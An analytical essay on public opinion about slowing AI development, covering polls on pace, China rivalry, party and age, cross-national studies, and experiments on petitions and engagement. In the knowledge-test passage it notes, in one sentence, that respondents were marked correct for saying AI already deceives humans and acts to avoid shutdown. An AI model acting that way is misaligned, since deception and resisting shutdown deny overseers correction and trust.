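People's reasons for worrying about AI are relevant to which kind of slowdown they would support. In its poll ending on 1 June, YouGov asked whether people agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, a claim adapted from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Only 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. In the same poll, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, so at least 43% of the Americans polled thought this without agreeing with the claim about superintelligence. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, while 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing and 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers.

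People who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast can want different things slowed. Someone who mainly fears losing her job wants employers to adopt AI more slowly, and might not care how quickly companies train models that never leave the laboratory. Someone who fears that an AI system will escape human control wants slower training instead. The proposals that AI executives made in September 2026 concerned training frontier models, so a majority for "slower" is weaker evidence of support for those proposals than it appears to be.

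The majority that supports slowing AI includes people who see good in it. In the same YouGov poll, 65% agreed with Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, that AI will open up ways of doing things that we can't yet imagine. In ABC's poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally.

### Whether the majority survives rivalry with China

Favouring slower AI is easy when a poll question includes no argument against it. The usual argument is that China would overtake the United States, and pollsters have tried to measure how much hearing it reduces support.

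The AI Policy Institute polled 1,040 Americans in June 2024. TIME reports that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible so that the United States would be the first to have extremely powerful AI. However, the poll described the careful option as a way to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Respondents could therefore have chosen it because of rivalry with China, so the question does not show whether they would put caution ahead of that rivalry. The institute also asked what the United States should do with its lead in AI. Half wanted to use it to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing requirements, while 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over Beijing.

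The Napolitan News Service, which publishes polls by Scott Rasmussen, described the trade-off more evenly. In March 2026 it asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulation that might allow countries like China to become the world leader. A plurality of 43% chose limited regulation as the bigger risk, while 33% chose strict regulation and 23% weren't sure (Napolitan News Service, 2026).

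America's New Majority Project found the opposite. In its undated poll, a plurality agreed that the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development at home. Its question named the Communist Party and presented China as having already taken the lead, while Napolitan's asked voters to consider only that China might do so. Under a heading on how to use the data, the project says that the threat of China can soften support for restrictions, though it concedes that rapid development remains a minority position.

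An organization's interests often show in the questions it chooses. TechNet (2025), which represents technology companies, surveyed about 2,000 people and found that 69% were very or somewhat concerned that adversaries like China "could be winning the race" on AI. The same share agreed that a single national standard was important so that companies have clear rules and the country stays competitive. Only 13% disagreed, but TechNet gave two attractive reasons for the policy and none against it. The AI Policy Institute's mention of terrorists similarly favored the other side. The sponsor therefore matters more when interpreting results on China than results on pace, where campaigners and news organizations get similar figures.

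Ratings of importance suggest that rivalry with China is a concern for many Americans but not their main one. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important aim for the government, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. In June 2026, 43% told the Pew Research Center (2026) that it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, while 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. Respondents could rate everything highly, so many evidently chose not to rate competition with China highly.

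### Slower than now, but faster than China

CBS News found in September 2026 that most Americans wanted to slow AI down, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports similar results from a March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive, and a majority also supported maintaining America's lead and slowing China's development of AI.

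These answers are consistent if America has speed to spare. Let $u$ be the speed at which American companies now improve AI and $c$ the speed of Chinese companies. A person who holds both views wants a new American speed $u'$ such that

$$c < u' < u$$

and there is one whenever $u$ is greater than $c$. Someone who believes that American companies are far quicker can want them to ease off and still stay in front. If $c$ is equal to or greater than $u$, no such speed exists, and the only way to satisfy both wishes is for China to slow down as well.

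In the Pew Research Center's June survey, three times as many Americans said China is more advanced in developing AI as said the United States is, although many were not sure. A country can be behind and moving faster, so this isn't quite a belief about $c$ and $u$. But people who think China is already ahead will probably find it hard to see how the United States could slow down and still win.

The two majorities may also consist partly of different people. If 55% want to slow AI and 55% want to outpace China, as few as 10% might want both. People who answer the two questions separately also have no reason to reconcile them. When a question has forced them to choose, the result has ranged from a four-to-one majority for caution in the Fox poll to a plurality that feared China more. So most Americans probably do want slower AI, but they hold that preference loosely, and how far an argument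 about China would change their minds depends on the argument.

The obvious way to have both would be an agreement under which China slows down too. That would suit the half of the AI Policy Institute's respondents who wanted no country to build powerful AI, and perhaps the majority in the Change Research survey who wanted to slow China's development. Without an agreement, a president who refuses to slow AI because of China and a senator who wants to slow it can each correctly cite the part of the CBS poll that supports their position.

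### Party and age

Majorities of Democrats and Republicans both think AI is moving too fast. How far apart they are varies from poll to poll.

| Question and dates | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is moving too fast, 9–11 May 2026 | 77% | 69% | 68% | YouGov |
| AI is advancing too quickly, 29 May–1 June 2026 | 71% | 59% | 66% | YouGov |
| AI in the US is developing too quickly, 24–28 September 2026 | 76% | – | 54% | Labow |
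| The government does too little to regulate AI, 9–13 October 2026 | 80% | 66% | 54% | The Pulse of NH |

In May, Democrats were 5 to 9 points more likely than Republicans to say AI was developing too fast. By late September the gap was 22 points, which is probably too wide to be sampling error alone. Democrats' views had barely changed, while the share of Republicans who said AI was developing too fast had fallen by 12 to 14 points. Trump had rejected a slowdown in the meantime, and Republicans may have followed him, since voters often adopt the position of their own party's leader.

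There is good reason to doubt this account. CBS News polled people after Trump's refusal, only a week before AP-NORC did, and found that views on AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship". Its questions covered more than the pace of AI development, but a week is a short time for a party's supporters to change their minds. Part of the widening may therefore come from comparing YouGov's respondents with AP-NORC's. Repeating the same question with the same pollster would show whether it does.

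Mentioning China doesn't always make Republicans want faster AI development, although the Los Angeles Times reports that they are more likely than Democrats to call competition with countries like China highly important. Napolitan found that 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats thought limited regulation was the bigger risk. The parties may not differ, since the margin of error on that gap would be about 7 points if the sample had about 350 voters from each party. But Republicans were clearly not the more hawkish party in that poll. Change Research found that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even when the question warned that America might give up its advantage to China.

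Polls conflict on whether older or younger people are more likely to support slowing AI. In early May, 79% of people aged 65 and over told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30. Axios reports a similar pattern, except that Generation Z was more cautious than millennials. It found that 91% of baby boomers, 77% of Generation X, 63% of millennials and 74% of Generation Z wanted companies to go slowly. AP-NORC found the reverse in September, and Pointer gives the figures as 70% for people under 30 and 60% for those aged 60 and over. In the Fox poll, too, voters under 30 were more likely than average to favour a slower pace, and those aged 65 and over were more likely to favour forging ahead.

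The polls may differ because of how they recruited people. AP-NORC drew its sample at random from a probability-based panel and Fox drew its sample at random from a voter file, while YouGov pays people who sign up for its panel. If YouGov's younger volunteers are unusually fond of technology, the random samples deserve more trust, and young Americans support a slower pace at least as much as older Americans do. Fox's mention of China might also explain its result, if that matters more to older voters, but AP-NORC's question didn't mention China.

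Young people are also more negative about AI than older people on other questions. Pew found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Gallup (2026) found that the share of 18-to-29-year-olds who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year. Young people use chatbots far more than older people, so neither unfamiliarity nor a dislike of new gadgets convincingly explains their view.

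### Beyond the United States

Americans' views may not be typical, because most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States. The best comparison comes from an experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each country. Quotas matched each sample to the country's population on age, gender and education, but the samples were not random.

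Lundgren and Tallberg measured what people want from AI regulation but did not ask how fast AI should develop. They used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between two made-up policies. Each policy aimed at innovation or safety, relied on government or the companies themselves, and operated nationally or internationally. A computer assigned these features at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the choice. Respondents compared policies for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, each time after reading a balanced account of risks and benefits. This method makes it harder to give the answer that sounds best, because a policy often combines attractive and unattractive features.

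Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy if it aimed at safety than if it aimed at innovation. The differences for government over companies, and for international over national rules, were about a quarter of that size. These 12 points are harder to compare with an ordinary poll than they look, because in many pairs both policies had the same aim. Suppose that the computer picked each policy's aim independently and with equal odds. Half the pairs would then have differed in aim, and if people chose the safety policy in a share $q$ of those pairs, the gap between the two aims would be

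$$\tfrac{1}{2}q-\tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)=q-\tfrac{1}{2}$$

A gap of 0.12 gives $q=0.62$, so when people had to choose between a policy for safety and one for innovation, they chose safety about 62% of the time. This preference is clear but much weaker than in the Fox News poll, where 80% chose care over speed.

The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant ($p=0.072$): if people had no preference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about the growth that technology brings.

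Chinese respondents were nevertheless among the most likely to agree that AI requires regulation, along with the British and the Americans. This is perhaps the clearest example of why support for regulation should not be counted as support for a slowdown. Many people in China seem to want the state to govern AI firmly, but with no clear wish for it to put safety ahead of innovation.

The study also offers evidence on whether an agreement with China could reconcile the two American wishes. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. International regulation therefore had the least appeal in the two countries whose agreement would matter most. But international regulation is not the same as a mutual slowdown, and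 Americans might be more supportive of a deal that visibly bound China.

People who thought AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety. Left–right ideology made no difference. Respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than others. Politicians tend to meet these people, which may give them a misleading impression of public opinion.

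Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in government was unrelated to whether people thought AI needs regulation. This suggests that distrust of government does not lead people to give up on regulation, although the survey measured general trust in government rather than belief that anyone could control AI.

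## Whether the same people hold both beliefs

Most people expect advanced AI and most want it slowed, but the two groups may only partly overlap. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey is the best source for measuring the overlap, because the same 2,000 adults said both what they expected and what they wanted.

The Future of Life Institute reports that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI, while 12% opposed it, and that 64% supported an "immediate pause" until the technology is proven safe. Respondents rated each policy separately, so at least 37% must have supported both. When asked how companies should develop each kind of AI, only 5% chose "as quickly as possible". For expert-level AI, 17% said nobody should ever develop it, and 40% wanted a halt until it is proven controllable and safe. For superhuman AI, the figures were 30% and about 34%.

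Rating policies one at a time makes it easy to agree with all of them. Bryson Gillette found that 52% of respondents who work in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, but heavy regulation was the most popular approach in that group. So at least 4% of them must have supported both, even though the two policies conflict. The 73% probably also includes some people who would have agreed to almost any policy that sounded reasonable.

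### How far the majorities overlap

If 75% of respondents expected expert-level AI, 25% did not. Suppose that every one of those 25% supported slow development. They would still account for only 25 of the 73 points of support, so the other 48 points must come from people who did expect expert-level AI. At least 48% of the sample therefore held both views. The overlap also cannot be larger than the smaller of the two groups, which is 73%. In general, if a share $e$ expects development and a share $s$ supports slowing it, the share $b$ that does both satisfies

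$$\max(0,\;e+s-1)\;\le\; b\;\le\;\min(e,s)$$

If the two answers were statistically independent, so that people who expect AI were no more or less likely than others to want it slowed, the overlap would be $e\times s$, or about 55%. The same calculation works for the other answers. All figures in the table are percentages of the sample.

| Expectation | Preference | Least possible overlap | Overlap if independent | Greatest possible overlap |
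|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level AI developed (75) | Slow, heavily regulated development (73) | 48 | 55 | 73 |
| Expert-level AI developed (75) | Immediate pause until safety is proven (64) | 39 | 48 | 64 |
| Superhuman AI developed (67) | Never develop superhuman AI, or not until proven safe (64) | 31 | 43 | 64 |
| Expert-level AI developed with minimal safeguards (about 50) | Slow, heavily regulated development (73) | 23 | 37 | 50 |

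The third row is the most direct comparison because both questions were about superhuman AI. In the other rows, the forecast was about expert-level AI, while the preference was about "advanced AI" in general. People in the last row want nearly the opposite of what they expect.

Both ends of these ranges are unlikely. The overlap in the first row would be 48% only if everyone who didn't expect expert-level AI wanted it slowed, and 73% only if none of them did. Even at the lower end, 64% of the people who expected expert-level AI would support slow development. Sampling error could move that 48% by up to about 4 points.

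The published tables don't show where in the range the true figure lies, because Bryson Gillette breaks down the answers by traits such as party, age, income and knowledge of AI, but doesn't break down preferences by expectations. Anyone with the raw data could find the figure in minutes by counting how many respondents gave each pair of answers. About 1,500 people expected expert-level AI and about 300 expected something to prevent it, so the margin of error on a difference in support between the two groups would be 5 to 6 points. An analyst could therefore detect a large difference and check whether it persists among people of the same age and education.

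The share of adults who both see AI as inevitable and support slowing its development could be much smaller. If half of those who expected expert-level AI also thought that nobody could prevent it, as few as about 10% of adults might both hold that belief and support slow development. If fewer than 27% of adults held that belief, there might be no overlap.

### People who know more about AI

Bryson Gillette also tested what respondents knew about AI by asking whether AI already has each of 16 capabilities, such as translating correctly or experiencing genuine emotions. People who answered at least 12 correctly counted as high scorers, and those who answered 7 or fewer correctly counted as low scorers.

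| | High scorers | Moderate scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Expect expert-level AI to be developed | 86% | 74% | 59% |
| Expert-level AI: never, or not until proven safe | 71% | 58% | 45% |
| Expect superhuman AI to be developed | 77% | 66% | 54% |
| Superhuman AI: never, or not until proven safe | 72% | 64% | 49% |

High scorers' published answers on how companies should develop expert-level AI add up to 109%, so one of these figures must be wrong. If the other two figures are correct, the 71% should be no more than 62%, which would also fit the total for the whole sample much better. High scorers' share would still be well above low scorers'. The figures for superhuman AI don't have this problem.

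High scorers were therefore more likely than low scorers to expect advanced AI and more likely to want it held back. If expecting AI made people stop caring about rules, high scorers should have been less likely to want it held back. At least 49% of high scorers must have both expected superhuman AI and opposed building it before someone proves it safe. At most 49% of low scorers can have held both views. Apart from rounding, then, holding both views can't be less common among people who know more about AI.

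This is evidence against a simple kind of fatalism, in which people who are sure something is coming stop caring how it comes, but it is weak evidence of whether they would sign a petition. Low scorers also seem more willing to leave the matter to the industry, since their first choice to decide how to develop advanced AI was technology companies, while high scorers preferred international scientific organizations.

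This comparison supports only cautious conclusions. The figures are group averages, so among high scorers, those who expect superhuman AI could still be less cautious than those who don't. The pattern also varies with how the sample is divided. People aged 55 and over were more likely than younger people to expect advanced AI and more likely to oppose developing it under current conditions, which fits the pattern for knowledge. But college graduates were also more likely to expect it, and they were overrepresented among those content with how companies are developing expert-level AI.

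Education might also explain part of the gap between high and low scorers. In the high group 53% had a college education, compared with 22% of the low group. College graduates were 8 points more likely than others to expect expert-level AI, so the difference in education would by itself produce a gap of roughly

$$(0.53-0.22)\times 8\approx 2.5\ \text{points}$$

The actual gap was 27 points. The effect on preferences is probably small too. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, 68% of college graduates and 58% of others wanted the government rather than companies to lead on safety standards. Applying the same calculation to that 10-point difference gives an effect of about 3 points, while high and low scorers differed by 23 points on superhuman AI.

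Careless answering is a more serious concern. Someone who clicks through a survey without reading it will do badly on a test of 16 questions and will also choose both "developed" and "not until proven safe" less often than most people. Low scorers were less likely than high scorers to be persuaded by almost any reason for or against developing AI. For example, 68% of low scorers thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 91% of high scorers. Possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI for 48% of low scorers and 79% of high scorers. Low scorers may have weaker opinions, but a group containing many careless respondents would produce the same figures. The AI Policy Institute weights its polls partly by whether respondents pass attention checks. Bryson Gillette doesn't mention attention checks in its description of its methods.

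The test may also have favored worried people. Respondents earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. Someone who assumed the worst about AI would have answered both questions correctly without knowing much about it.

People who call themselves knowledgeable answered differently from those who did well on the test. Of those claiming advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 39% of technology workers, 39% of daily AI users and 39% of low scorers on the test. People who work in the industry have an interest in its growth. But if self-described experts do know more than others, learning about AI doesn't reliably make people cautious.

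### Why someone might hold both views

The simplest explanation is that people distinguish what they think will happen from what they want to happen. Answers about superhuman AI support this. According to Bryson Gillette, 30% said that nobody should ever develop it, but very few predicted that nobody ever would. Most of those who wanted it never to be developed must therefore have either expected it eventually or been unsure. The distinction doesn't explain, however, why so many people expect companies to do what the public opposes.

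Distrust may be part of the reason. People who want strict rules but think nobody will enforce them have good reason to expect AI to be developed quickly and carelessly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% said it had done too much. Even among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the United States, 43% said the government had done too little, according to the centre's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), which covers an earlier survey from February and March.

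Much of the public also doubts that politicians will provide those rules. In the September 2026 AP-NORC poll, reported by the Los Angeles Times, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who wants stronger protection for children, didn't think the Democrats would do a better job than the president. "You're all just sitting there," she said of politicians in Washington. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than Trump, 24% said "about the same" on AI regulation, more than on any other issue. But 73% of Democrats thought she would have handled it better.

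Low confidence in the government also predates Trump's return to office. Fox News (2026) reports that 63% of voters in January lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, about the same share as in 2023, while 36% had at least some confidence. In a later Fox News poll, 77% called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. If a single group of voters had given both sets of answers, at least 40% of them would consider federal action urgent while doubting the government's ability to regulate AI.

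People trust companies even less. Gallup found in 2026 that 27% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development and 82% didn't trust technology executives to regulate themselves, according to *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. At least 54% must have both wanted slower development and distrusted the executives who were setting its pace.

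This helps explain why people ask for regulation from a government they distrust. They can think the government is a poor regulator and still prefer it to none. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute presented voters with arguments for each side and asked them to choose. 62% wanted the government to set safety standards and check whether companies met them, 24% preferred to leave this to the companies, and 14% weren't sure. 65% wanted companies to be required to submit their most advanced models for government review before release, while 22% preferred voluntary review.

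Distrust of government may nevertheless weaken support for slowing AI. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) compared individual answers from a nationally representative 2023 US survey. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support both slowing AI development and banning some AI systems. People who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support restrictions. The link between distrust of government and weaker support would fit fatalism if people stop asking for things they don't expect to get. It could equally mean that people who dislike government in general distrust it and oppose regulation of any kind. Lundgren and Tallberg found no such link in their seven-country survey.

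Another possibility is that people think AI can be steered but not stopped. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute suggested something like this to TIME in 2024. He said voters didn't see a complete stop as an option but also thought it risky to give the industry free rein, so they wanted "some third way", in which development continues with guardrails. If he is right, belief in inevitability might even encourage regulation, because people who have ruled out stopping AI would want to guide it instead.

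The results TIME published give little support to Colson's reading. Half of the people polled wanted to keep every country from building powerful AI. Earlier polling by his institute found that 75% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans wanted American policy to keep AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities. People who thought AI couldn't be stopped would be unlikely to choose such ambitious goals, unless they were only saying what they wished would happen. Colson also said that his institute had offered respondents the third way as an option, and people often choose the option that sounds like a compromise.

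Some of Bryson Gillette's results fit Colson's reading better. An immediate pause was among the three most popular policies for low scorers, households earning under $50,000 and people without a college education, all of whom were less likely than average to expect expert-level AI. High scorers, college graduates and households earning $100,000 or more were more likely to expect it, and their top three policies were all forms of regulation. Perhaps people who are surer that AI is coming come to prefer regulating it to halting it. However, one group can support a pause more than another does and still rank it lower, if it supports the alternatives even more. High scorers were more cautious than low scorers on other questions, so they could have supported a pause as much as low scorers did.

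People may also reject a complete stop simply because they don't want one, which is how CBS News explains its September 2026 results. In May, two-thirds of Americans thought government policy certainly or probably would not ensure that AI is used appropriately, according to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). As with other questions about trust, respondents may have been judging the current government.

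## Experiments on how messages about AI affect political engagement

Three teams have published experiments that come fairly close to testing whether beliefs about AI discourage people from political action. One told some participants that AI would destroy jobs and others that it would create them. Another showed participants a politician's statement about AI and then invited them to sign a petition. The third gave participants a forecast of the year in which AI would threaten their jobs. None tried to vary whether people thought AI could be stopped, so their results are only indirect evidence about the fatalism hypothesis.

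### A future with fewer jobs

*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) begins with survey data from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy* (Tognetti, 2026) dates the survey to April and May 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. On average, respondents leaned towards thinking that AI replaces workers more than it creates work.

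ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* gives the average response as 3.16 on a five-point scale and calls this "well above the neutral midpoint". With 37,000 respondents, the difference from 3 is almost certainly not due to chance, but it is small. The average would have been the same if 84 of every 100 people had chosen the midpoint and the other 16 the next answer up.

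In the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, Granulo and colleagues found that people who saw AI as replacing workers were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology. Examples of such engagement are discussions, civic participation and helping to design technology policy. The pattern held among people with similar political views, attitudes to technology and social backgrounds. Still, someone who thinks life in general is getting worse might be gloomy about both AI and democracy without either view causing the other.

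Granulo and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and repeated it with 1,200 in the United States. Both samples were nationally representative, and the team registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. Participants read about a future in which AI either destroyed more jobs than it created or created more than it destroyed. Those who read about job losses reported a greater erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. An earlier preprint with the same title reported the same pattern from a single US experiment with 400 people.

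The size of the drop in engagement is less clear. Granulo and colleagues give only the direction of the effects in their abstract. ScienceBlog describes the UK effect as "very large" but gives no figure and doesn't separate trust from engagement. A text about mass unemployment could easily reduce people's trust in politics a lot while only slightly changing what they would do about AI. ScienceBlog also opens by imagining a reader who stops voting in local elections, but the experiments measured people's stated willingness to engage with AI developments, not whether they vote.

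The experiments also don't show which text made the difference, because they compared the two futures with each other and not with a group that read about neither. Suppose half of people would be willing to engage if they had read nothing. A ten-point gap could then mean that reading about job losses reduced willingness to 40%, or that reading about new jobs raised it to 60%. The second result would be much less worrying for anyone campaigning to slow AI, because the bad news would not have discouraged people.

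Both groups read about a future that seemed already settled, and neither text was about whether AI can be stopped. If being told that the future is settled discourages people, it should have discouraged both groups, and the effect would have cancelled out in the comparison. The difference between the groups must therefore come from what they read about jobs, or from something that job losses make people think or feel.

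Fatalism is one possible explanation. People who read that AI will take their jobs may conclude that nobody is in control of it. But the University of Vienna acknowledges that the team didn't study the psychological mechanism, and other explanations fit equally well. Christoph Fuchs offered one to the Austrian news agency APA, as reported in Krone's *Angst vor KI schmälert Vertrauen in Demokratie* ("Fear of AI diminishes trust in democracy"). He and Raff think that people expect politicians to protect them from harms such as losing their job, and lose trust in the whole system when politicians fail. Someone who feels let down in this way isn't necessarily fatalistic, and may be quite sure that the government could have acted. It is also possible that people don't want to discuss a technology that they have just read will take their jobs.

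The team's proposed remedy addresses inevitability more directly than its experiments do. Armin Granulo suggests telling people that the path AI takes "is not predetermined, but can be shaped through democratic choices". The idea is plausible, but the team reports no test of it. ScienceBlog nevertheless writes that participants seemed to understand that AI's path was open once they had seen the alternative text. But that text described a future with more jobs, which a person could believe is just as inevitable as one with fewer.

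### A politician's statement and three petitions

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a discussion paper that has not yet been peer reviewed. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender and region but leaned slightly towards the young and the left.

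A computer assigned respondents at random to one of four groups. The control group of 3,304 read no statement. The others read three paragraphs by a fictitious politician about automation and AI:

- In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote the technology.
- In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
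- In the balanced statement, the politician called the future uncertain, described both possibilities, and promised both kinds of policy.

Respondents then answered questions about what they had read, and could not continue until they got every answer right. Next they said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and gave their reasons. Finally they could choose one of three Change.org petitions, again optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, or decline to sign any.

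In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how much each statement changed the answers, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a change that is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Optimistic statement | Balanced statement | Pessimistic statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
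| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition, all countries | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8* |
| Willing to sign, United States | −5.1 | −5.1 | +2.4* |
| Willing to sign, Germany | −1.4* | −2.2* | +1.2* |
| Willing to sign, Italy | −1.9* | −3.0* | −0.7* |

People who read the balanced statement were more likely than the control group to want politicians to act, but less likely to be willing to sign anything. The same message can therefore increase support for intervention while reducing engagement, so majority support for AI regulation could grow without putting more pressure on politicians. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, for example, could not have detected this, because they asked people only which policies they preferred.

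The balanced statement told people that experts can't tell whether AI will be good or bad for workers, which is different from telling them that AI's future is open to choice. People can be uncertain whether it will rain without thinking that they have any say in the matter. The statement may also have made people feel that they know too little to sign a petition. One result supports this explanation. Before anyone read a statement, Battiston and colleagues asked respondents to write down their opinion of how automation and AI affect jobs, and the drop in willingness to sign came mainly from those who had no clear view.

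The results are hard to reconcile with those of Granulo and colleagues. The closest equivalent to their comparison is between the pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs, and the optimistic one, which predicted more. People who read the pessimistic statement were about 3.8 points more willing to sign a petition than those who read the optimistic one. Given the group sizes, the margin of error on that gap is roughly 2.6 points, so the gap is probably real. In the UK and US experiments, by contrast, the prospect of job losses made people less willing to engage.

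The promises may explain the difference. In the pessimistic statement, people read about a threat and a politician who intended to address it, while Granulo and colleagues varied only the future of jobs. Bad news might discourage people only when nobody offers a remedy, though nobody has tested this by adding and removing the promise. The studies also measured different outcomes. Signing a petition takes a minute, and two of the three petitions gave worried people something to support. "Engaging politically with AI developments" sounds like more work, and perhaps like something for people who enjoy technology.

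### Does politicizing AI reduce mobilization?

Battiston and colleagues found that an optimistic or balanced statement about AI made people slightly less willing to sign a petition. They draw a broader conclusion than this result supports, subtitling their paper "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential" and arguing that party leaders rarely talk about AI partly because a politician who raises the subject wins few active supporters.

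The pessimistic statement, which most resembles what a politician who wanted to slow AI would say, did not have this effect. Its estimated effect was an increase of 0.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.7 to 3.3. The data are therefore as compatible with a modest gain in mobilization as with no gain, but they make a large effect in either direction unlikely.

The drop was statistically significant only in the United States. This doesn't show that Germans and Italians are unaffected, because Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference between countries, and the American effect may look larger partly by chance. But a clear effect in only one of three countries is weak support for the subtitle's general claim about politics.

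"Politicizing" is a strong word for what respondents saw. The word usually means that parties take opposing sides on an issue and voters learn which side is theirs. Here, each respondent read one three-paragraph statement by an invented politician and nothing from an opponent. When asked whether the survey seemed politically oriented, 84% said no. Party loyalty and anger might have moved more people to act if a Democratic candidate had attacked a Republican for being soft on AI companies, but the experiment didn't test this.

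Fatigue might also explain the drop, since reading a text and answering questions about it could make people less willing to sign a petition, and the control group did neither. But people who read the pessimistic statement did the same task and were as willing to sign as the control group. Fatigue therefore can't fully explain the drop unless the pessimistic statement also motivated people enough to offset it, in which case the true effect of pessimism would be larger than 0.8 points.

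Other checks strengthen the findings. Some people, especially younger and less educated ones, dropped out when they reached the questions about the statement, which could have made the groups less alike. When Battiston and colleagues reweighted the data to correct for this, the effects became slightly stronger. When they kept only respondents who had made fewer than three mistakes, the effects roughly doubled. This may be because reading the statements properly increases their influence, or because people who read carefully are easier to influence for other reasons.

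The effects on opinion didn't last. Battiston and colleagues contacted 2,991 of the respondents again in December and January and found no difference between the groups in their demand for intervention or in the policies they favoured. A sample of that size would probably have revealed the pessimistic statement's 6.7-point effect if it had persisted in full, but could easily have missed an effect half as large. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the US presidential election and the German government had collapsed, and either event could have drawn respondents' attention away from the paragraph they had read in October.

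About half of the people in the follow-up survey said they had become politically active on automation and AI or planned to, mostly by talking about it with family, friends and colleagues. This is a broad definition of political activity, and people who agree to a second survey on a subject are also likely to be more interested in it than those who decline.

### Saying one will sign, and signing

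Almost 43% of the whole sample, about 4,900 people, said they would sign a petition. About 3%, or roughly 340 people, signed one, which is about one in fourteen of those who said they would.

Some of the others presumably meant what they said but then lost interest. Battiston and colleagues had wanted to show the link to Change.org as soon as people said they would sign, but the polling company didn't allow it, so the link appeared on the final screen, after many more questions. Respondents also had to leave the survey for another website and put their names to a public petition.

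People were more likely to follow through on some petitions than others. The last column below shows real signatures divided by intentions to sign, assuming that the control group's intentions were typical of the sample.

| Petition | Would sign it (control group) | Share of real signatures | Approximate share who followed through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 16% | 52% | 1 in 10 |
| Pessimistic | 17% | 36% | 1 in 16 |
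| Optimistic | 12% | 12% | 1 in 33 |

The optimistic petition did worst, and people may have expected it to. In the follow-up, respondents, even those who had chosen the optimistic petition, thought the balanced and pessimistic ones would attract far more signatures. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why an optimistic statement didn't make optimists more likely to sign it. If so, people are less willing to join an effort when they expect few others to join. The same might hold for petitions to slow AI, although the polls suggest that many people would join such a campaign if they knew about it.

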